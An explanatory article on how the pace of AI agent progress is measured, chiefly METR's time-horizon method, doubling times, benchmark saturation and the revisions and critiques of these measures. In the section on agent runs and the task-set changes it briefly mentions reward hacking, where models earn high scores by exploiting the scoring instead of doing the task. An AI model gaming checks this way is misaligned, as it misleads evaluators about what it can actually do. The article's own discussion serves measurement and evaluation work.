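# Measuring how fast AI agents are improving and spreading

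## What a measure of pace has to do

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. Most current agents combine a large language model, which produces text, with a surrounding program called the harness, which turns some of that text into actions such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file. The harness then passes the result back to the model, which picks the next action. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for another, an agent told to repair a faulty program may read the code, change it, run the checks, find that they fail and start over, for minutes or hours.

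Exam-style scores, the usual way of grading AI models, are poorly suited to AI agents. The Indian Express noted in April 2026 that people who use agents want to know how long one can work before it gets stuck. Researchers have since proposed many other indicators, which are quantities they measure repeatedly to track something they cannot measure directly.

Some indicators measure what agents can do, such as test scores and the time horizon, which is the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that an agent completes at a stated success rate. Others measure how much people use agents, such as the share of firms that run them. A third group measures the results of that use, from hours saved on a task to a company's earnings, with the one-person billion-dollar company as the extreme case. Ability, use and results can change independently. A price cut raises use without changing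 ability, and a firm may run agents all day and ship no more than before. The pace of one therefore can't be used to estimate the pace of the others unless somebody has shown the link.

### Level, pace and acceleration

An indicator's level is its value on a given date. Its pace is the change in that value per unit of time, and acceleration is an increase in pace. News reports often don't distinguish between the three. A record score is a level. Measuring pace takes two scores from different dates, and showing acceleration takes at least three, all on the same scale. In practice it takes many more, because individual scores are noisy.

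For a quantity that grows by a constant factor, the handiest expression of pace is the doubling time. If the quantity rises from x₁ to x₂ in t months, then

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(x₂/x₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. An indicator that rises from 10 to 50 in 14 months has a doubling time of 14 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 6 months. In the other direction, a doubling time of T months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year.

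| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2× | 4× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 11× |
| 4 months | 8× | 64× |
| 3 months | 16× | 256× |

Doubling times of seven and four months sound similar, but after two years the results differ by a factor of six.

### Acceleration depends on the scale

Suppose a hypothetical indicator reads 10, 20, 40 and 80 in successive years. On an ordinary scale its growth accelerates, because the yearly gains are 10, 20 and 40. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal factors, its growth is steady, because it doubles every year. Every exponential growth curve accelerates on an ordinary scale, so saying that AI progress is accelerating means little until the speaker names the scale. Acceleration on a logarithmic scale is the stronger claim, because it requires the doubling time to shrink.

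*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested for acceleration in four indicators of ability, including the time horizon on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and measured how far each one missed the later readings. Three of the four indicators had sped up relative to a straight line. The best fit for these was a pair of lines, with progress two to three times faster among reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A single straight line best fitted the fourth indicator, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, though Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics,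 where software can check answers, so the finding may not carry over to other work.

Logarithms suit hours, users and dollars, which have no fixed ceiling. Shares, such as benchmark scores and rates of AI use, cannot exceed 100%, so a country at 60% cannot double its rate. The usual remedy is to convert shares to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share. A move from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds by 0.71, while a move from 50% to 52%, also two percentage points, raises them by only 0.08. A move from 96% to 98% raises them by 0.71 again, because the remaining share has halved. A share that follows the common S-shaped (logistic) curve becomes a straight line in log-odds, so the flattening near the top no longer looks like a loss of pace.

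Whether that picture is right depends on what the number is for. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, points out in a note on metrics of agent ability that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. For such cases it describes a scale that counts the nines, so 90% scores 1, 99% scores 2 and 99.9% scores 3, with no upper limit.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose computing budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays flat, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The paper proves that the gap between them eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, but can persist forever on a measure without one. The same test results can be reported either way, as a percentage score, which has a ceiling, or as a count of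 nines, which does not. The paper illustrates the difference with two software engineers. One checks an agent's work every few hours and wants fewer errors per check, so she will notice less and less difference between the cheap model and the expensive one. Her colleague wants to hand over the longest task he can at a tolerable error rate, and he keeps gaining from the expensive model.

### Why one benchmark cannot carry a long series

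A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is not enough to follow agents over time, though testing every new model on a good one would be the simplest method. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, illustrates the problem. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people without preparation solved all 135 games, while the best model scored 0.37%. The scoring rule widens the gap by squaring the ratio of human to machine moves, so an agent that finishes a level in 100 moves where a person needs 10 earns 1%.

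The top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to nearly 100%, in at least one set-up, in less than six months. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

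| Model | Score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (standard harness) | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.4 |

As in the invented series, the real models' scores rise by more points at each step but by about the same amount in log-odds. The table shows the size of the steps but not the pace, because the steps took different lengths of time. Also, an ARC-AGI-3 score is an average of efficiencies rather than the share of games solved.

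Benchmarks usually last longer than this, but they follow the same pattern. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Two later models scored 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which limits legitimate scores to near 93%, so the slow gains after 2023 reflect the exam's ceiling and are not evidence that models stopped improving. A harder exam then replaced MMLU, with a best score of 13.4% at its release, and nobody can say how that score relates to 90% on MMLU. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that a series of such tests provides no basis for a long trend line.

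Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models score close to the ceiling and their scores no longer differ by more than the margin of error. They compared the best and fifth-best models on 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. That count depends on how the margin of error is calculated. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the top five models on a 400-question test score between 88% and 90%, this method gives a saturation index of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, but counting all 400 questions gives 0.44. When they counted every question across the whole sample, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. The ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, so the results are more reliable for identifying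 the most saturated benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

### Joining tests together

Item-response theory offers a way around the short life of single tests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe it as a set of statistical techniques for learning the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items jointly, from the record of who succeeded at what. School testing has long relied on it. In a common version,

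log-odds of success = slope × (ability − difficulty)

where the slope expresses how sharply an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a slope of 1, an agent one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time.

Suppose agent A scores 50% on an easy test, agent B scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on a hard one, and agent C scores 50% on the hard one. With a slope of 1 on both tests, B is 2.2 units above A and C is 1.4 units above B, so C is 3.6 units above A even though they never took the same test. This comparison is possible only because B took both tests, and the method can't work without some overlap of this kind. Real applications estimate hundreds of such values at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, works this way.

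The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. It also relies on one number to summarize an agent's ability, which is hard to justify if the agent excels at mathematics but struggles to use a web browser. Putting scores on a common scale also does not show that the tests measured anything important.

### Tests for an indicator

Any indicator of pace, whether it comes from tests, usage or business results, has to answer the same six questions.

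- Comparability: do equal values, and equal changes, mean the same thing in different years?
- Range: does it register both the weakest and the strongest systems over the period of interest?
- Construct validity: does it measure the thing people take it to measure?
- Delay: how long after a change in the world does the number move?
- Cost of repetition: can somebody afford to measure it again, the same way, every few months?
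- Resistance to targeting: does it keep its meaning once the companies it grades try to raise it?

Scores on the same tasks may not be comparable if the models were run in different harnesses. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with two settings switched on, one that keeps the model's reasoning between moves and one that summarises old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 38.3%, against 7.8% in the official harness. OpenAI's own account is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but those two figures imply a fivefold rise, so they may not come from the same set of games. Even a tripling to 38.3% is about 1.4 in log-odds, as much as a whole step between record models in the table above. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch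 index, notes that the results it collects from outside sources generally do not use the same harness for different models.

Construct validity is a term from psychology, where researchers test for traits such as personality that they cannot observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. For a benchmark to be valid, its tasks should cover all the important parts of the ability, and its scores should predict performance in real settings. Its scores should also agree with those from other tests of the same ability and not with those from tests of something else. The paper reviewed 445 benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024 and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and only 53.4% offered any evidence of validity. Most of today's agent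 tests are newer than that sample, but there is still a gap between test scores and performance on real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute gave six models real tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it sets for employees.

The faster a quantity changes, the more a delay in reporting it matters. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's score on the day the model began to roll out, whereas a survey may describe the situation six months earlier. If the quantity doubles every four months, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 2.8.

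Measuring pace requires measuring a level repeatedly, and cost determines whether that happens. The ARC-AGI-3 run with the standard harness cost $26,000 for one model. Human comparisons can cost more. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, which would bring the total to at least about $32,000 for one such task.

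Targeting is the hardest to rule out, because the companies that build agents also read the charts. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed over time-horizon scores. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. ARC Prize attributes the model's jump in score to stronger reasoning. But Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, and it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning interprets this as a sign of training on similar puzzles, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that it delays saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle the matter.

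## Task tests timed against human experts

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and worked out for each agent the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Because the time horizon is a length of human working time, one scale can in principle cover both the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of 2026. METR has since applied the method to newer models and has changed the task set twice.

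### The tasks and the human times

The original set had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours. The team wrote the other 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). These are single steps in a developer's work that take between one and 30 seconds, and they make it possible to measure models from before 2023.

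| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics chips, with a 30-fold gain as the goal |

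Software scores every task. The instructions state what counts as success, and the worker needs no knowledge of earlier conversations or of an organisation's habits.

To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA steps, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

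A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits times that differ by multiples, and a single very slow attempt distorts it less. The team had no human times for 21 of the tasks and used researchers' estimates instead. The calculation leaves out failed attempts, though nearly half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%, but that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

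The people METR hired knew their field but not the particular project. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A repair that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

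### The agent runs

METR publishes new readings on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also describes how an evaluation works. Staff first connect the model to a harness (METR calls it a scaffold) and try it on a small development set. They use these trials to choose a harness that suits the model and to fix failures unrelated to its ability, such as a misread command format. They then run the agent six times on each task in the main test set, limiting its time and the amount of text it may process. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task. Repeated runs are necessary because the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

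After the runs, staff look for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks per model. METR doesn't test every release, and in May 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. The model with the highest point on the chart is therefore not always the strongest on the market.

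METR converts each result to success or failure before any further calculation. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For the others, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. On HCAST, the threshold is the target score the human testers also had to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score people achieved in seven to nine hours.

Some tasks are very similar, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family of one. Without the weights, it would count 16 times as much, and an agent that was good at that one kind of task would seem more capable overall than it is.

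### From successes to a horizon

The next step is to fit a curve for each agent that predicts its success from the human time of the task:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

Log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, which rises by one each time the human time doubles. The slope b is how much the log-odds fall with each doubling, and a sets the agent's overall level. METR estimates a and b from the agent's successes and failures by logistic regression. The formula has the same form as the one in item-response theory, except that each task's difficulty comes from human time instead of the agents' results.

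At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so log₂(human time) equals a/b and the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). For any other success rate p,

horizon at p = 50% horizon ÷ 2^(ln(p/(1−p))/b)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has a = 0.6 × log₂(120), or about 4.14. At 80% success the odds are four to one, and ln 4 is 1.386. Dividing by the slope gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings below 120 minutes. Since 2^2.31 is about 4.96, that is 120 / 4.96, or about 24 minutes. The same curve predicts the agent's success rate on tasks of other lengths.

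| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

This agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It still solves nearly a quarter of tasks four times as long as its horizon, but it is 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute or less. That is one reason METR publishes no 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, for which reliable human times are hard to get, and a few faulty tasks could determine the result.

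Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. Individual models can fall outside this range. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model on the original task set, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. That ratio of almost 11 implies a slope of about 0.4. Older models had already reached about 27 minutes at 80%, so a user who needed reliable results would have seen little improvement. Over the whole series up to early 2025, though, the two horizons doubled at nearly the same pace, every 207 days at 50% and every 204 days at 80%.

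### Common misreadings

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person, though people often take them for the time an agent can work on its own. For example, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a 2026 newsletter article, describes METR as a group that tests how long AI systems can handle tasks autonomously. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they write code faster, often get it right without trial and error, and have less to look up. An agent could finish an eight-hour task in one hour, or run for eight hours on a task it never solves.

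An agent can sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes in the 2025 paper, completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. The introduction to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* incorrectly describes the horizon as the longest task an agent can do, though the piece later explains the curve fit correctly.

An agent may consistently succeed or consistently fail at a task near its time horizon. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when it estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is only a rough guide to which tasks an agent finds hard, so repeating a failed attempt will often be useless.

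An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of somebody's job. A person in that job has background knowledge that METR's testers lacked. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that software can't score, and METR's tasks cover only a few technical fields. In follow-up work, METR found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their output as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score.

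METR doesn't count a long list of short jobs as one long task. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### The readings from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

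The table below gives 50% horizons with confidence intervals. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 revision, and Lee reported the value for Claude Opus 4.6 in April.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes | 3.3 |
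| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range | |

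METR obtains the intervals by resampling. It draws 10,000 artificial data sets from the real one, choosing at random first among task families, then tasks, then runs, and calculates the horizon for each. The spread of these horizons shows how much the estimate might have differed if METR had collected other tasks of the same kind.

The intervals of neighbouring models overlap, which makes their order look less certain than it is. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI models. If METR happened to pick easy ones, it would overestimate every model's horizon. Because the models share this error, it largely cancels out of the ratio between two horizons. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon.

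Based on the two values alone, the horizon doubled every 4.6 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Using the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 instead of its central value gives a range of about 3.5 to 5.5 months. So even a very uncertain last point leaves a usable estimate over three years, but not over short periods. The value for Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. Taken literally, that is a doubling time of two months, but Lee points out that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical accident.

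For the 2025 paper, researchers read transcripts of failed runs by a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and by o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, to find out why time horizons had grown longer. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in 2 of its 32. The most common problem for o1 was giving up too early, which happened in 16 of its failures and 8 of GPT-4's. Since o1 solved more of the tasks, its failures came from harder ones, so these counts don't show that it was more inclined to give up. They do fit the researchers' view that agents had become better at adapting to their mistakes.

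### Changes to the task set and the calculation

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 and now calls the original version 1.0. The update added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228, and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others. Many of the old tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that made reward hacking easy. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. As a result, the upper end of the interval around Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

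METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new values lay within the old intervals, but they didn't all move in the same direction.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
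| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The values fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the same models now show faster progress. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, the doubling time is 6.2 months with the old values and 4.9 months with the new ones. METR attributes this to new tasks that probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had no strict rule for selecting the new tasks, and it considers a better task set worth the change in what it measures.

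Version 1.1 also replaced METR's own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. Only GPT-4o's and o3's scores differed by more than chance would explain, and both models did better with Vivaria. METR also compared the programs on the new tasks, using three models, and found almost no difference. It concluded that the change of software explains only a small part of the revisions.

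On 3 March 2026, METR made a second revision to correct a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a curve fit from producing extreme values when data are scarce. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month of progress if the doubling time is 89 days. The change is small compared with the confidence intervals, but it makes the trend look slightly less steep because it affects recent models most.

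Because of these revisions, one model can have several published horizons. GPT-5's include 138 minutes in version 1.0, 214 minutes in the January table, and about three hours in Lee's article, which appeared after the correction. Comparing one model's horizon from an old article with another's from the current page can overstate or understate progress by months.

### The start date sets the pace

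METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The original paper estimated a doubling time of 207 days for models from 2019 to early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. The January 2026 revision reported a different doubling time for each of three start dates.

| Models released since | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year at the 1.1 rate | Horizon reaches one working month |
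|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6× | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× | February 2027 |

The last column projects each rate forward from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 to 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as a month of work. The projected dates span 17 months, though all three rates come from the same set of measurements. Readers of an article that quotes a doubling time therefore also need to know the start date used to calculate it.

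None of the three figures is the single correct one. The figure starting in 2019 covers the longest period, but it uses old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't retest for version 1.1. It is also heavily influenced by models with horizons of seconds, where the tasks are single steps that today's users would hardly recognise as agent work. The 89-day figure describes recent progress best, but it rests on few models, and METR's table gives no interval for it. Picking a start date after looking at the chart also risks choosing the point where a lucky run of good models began.

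Some evidence suggests that the pace really increased. For models since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 that excludes the full series' 197 days. In the original paper, o3 was already further above the trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Epoch AI's two-line fit also suggests an increase. The measured increase could still come from the scale used to measure it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

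METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line on an ordinary scale or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. It rejects the S-shaped logistic curve because its early part looks exponential, so without any sign of slowing, tiny differences in the data would lead to completely different predictions of where growth ends.

New models don't quickly show which rate is right. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Starting from 320 minutes, the three rates predict horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours for Opus 4.6. Its measured horizon of 12 hours is higher than all three predictions, but the interval of 5 to 66 hours includes them.

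### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR needs some tasks that an agent usually solves and some that it usually doesn't to locate the agent's horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval is so high because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

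As a rough calculation, suppose that all 31 of the long tasks take a person exactly eight hours and that an agent's curve has a slope of 0.6. The agent would solve about 20 of the tasks (65%) with a horizon of 16 hours, and about 24 (77%) with a horizon of 32 hours. Doubling the horizon therefore adds about four solved tasks, while luck in the choice of tasks can easily shift the count by two or three.

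The human times are also least reliable for the long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. Timing more people would help, but it is expensive, and people succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks in the original study.

Mythos Preview's value is therefore best read as a lower limit. It shows that the model could do most of the tasks in METR's set as it stood in the spring of 2026. It can't show whether the doubling time was still falling, because a model with a 40-hour horizon would have produced nearly the same results.

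### The update of November 2026

METR published a new version of its time horizon chart on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of publicly available models on skills that matter for AI research and development. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's same-day report on the update. METR had added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. AI ability continued to grow exponentially on tasks whose results software can check.

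Newsroom America gives the doubling time in the original chart as four months, but the original paper's figure was about seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR later calculated for models since 2023, and a reader who takes it as the 2025 starting point would miss that METR's estimate changed.

The post includes robustness checks and appendices on how METR estimated task difficulty, on diagnostics for the time horizon, and on a modelling method called MCI. The difficulty estimates matter because the trend at the upper end depends on them. If people need only half as long for the longest tasks as METR assumes, the strongest models' horizons would be too high by up to one doubling. The horizons of weaker models would hardly change, because they depend on shorter tasks with measured human times. The error would look like several months of extra progress.

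The update also addresses a limitation that longer tasks can't remove. AI companies have improved their models' programming and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. It works well when software can check an answer immediately, but is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. METR's timed tasks can all be checked by software, so they test agents on the kind of work that this training improves most. AI research also includes work that is hard to check, so a rising time horizon could overstate how much of the research agents can do.

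Figures OpenAI published the same week suggest a similar gap. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on their own in 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 should succeed on about 77% of three-hour tasks. The comparison is loose because METR's 12-hour estimate was for another company's model and OpenAI estimated the human times for its own tasks. Newsroom America says experts disagree about how to interpret the difference between the two kinds of test.

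Two of METR's new tests called for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance.

The newest models had nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rates work by models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the verdict that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful or the verdict also covers weaker models. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming UC Berkeley professor, welcomed the more creative tests. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, and he thinks a fuller understanding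 will take much more research.

These grades show the direction of change but not a pace that can be compared with the time horizon. They have no unit, so the distance from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be expressed as a number of doublings. They also depend on researchers applying the same standard in both years. Matt Putz, a contributor to METR's post, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

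## Whether a time horizon means the same thing across years and kinds of work

METR's chart plots GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's of 12 hours on one logarithmic axis. Reading a pace of improvement from it means assuming that going from 3 minutes to 6 took about as much improvement as going from 3 hours to 6. Applying it to other occupations also means assuming that an hour of programming is comparable to an hour of legal or office work. Several researchers tested these assumptions in 2026. In their tests, the chart was fairly reliable as a record of pace on METR's own tasks, but much less reliable as a guide to the hours themselves or to other kinds of work.

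### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula takes for granted that a task gets harder for an AI model by the same amount each time its human time doubles. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models. In simplified form, their equation is

log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log₂ human time)

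where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined end to end. They required only that f never falls, so a longer task can't count as easier on average. All 26 models share the same f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. A fuller version of the equation also allows single tasks, and whole families of similar tasks, to be harder or easier than their length suggests.

If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line. It is close to straight below 2 minutes and above 30 minutes, but nearly flat in between. For AI models, METR's 25-minute tasks are on average hardly more difficult than its 3-minute tasks. Tasks in this range still differ in difficulty, but human time is a poor predictor of which ones are hard. Nguyen and Fithian don't identify a cause for the flat stretch, and another collection of tasks might have one elsewhere or none at all.

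To illustrate the effect on the horizon with invented numbers, suppose difficulty rises by 0.2 units per doubling inside the flat stretch and by one unit per doubling above it, with a slope of 0.6. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is 3.3 doublings, as is going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

| Agent has an even chance at | Next target, ten times as long | Added difficulty | Agent's current success at the target |
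|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.66 units | 40% |
| 30 minutes | 5 hours | 3.3 units | 12% |

The weaker agent already solves 40% of the 30-minute tasks, so a small improvement multiplies its time horizon by ten. The stronger agent needs five times as much improvement to multiply its horizon by ten, but the two increases look identical on METR's chart.

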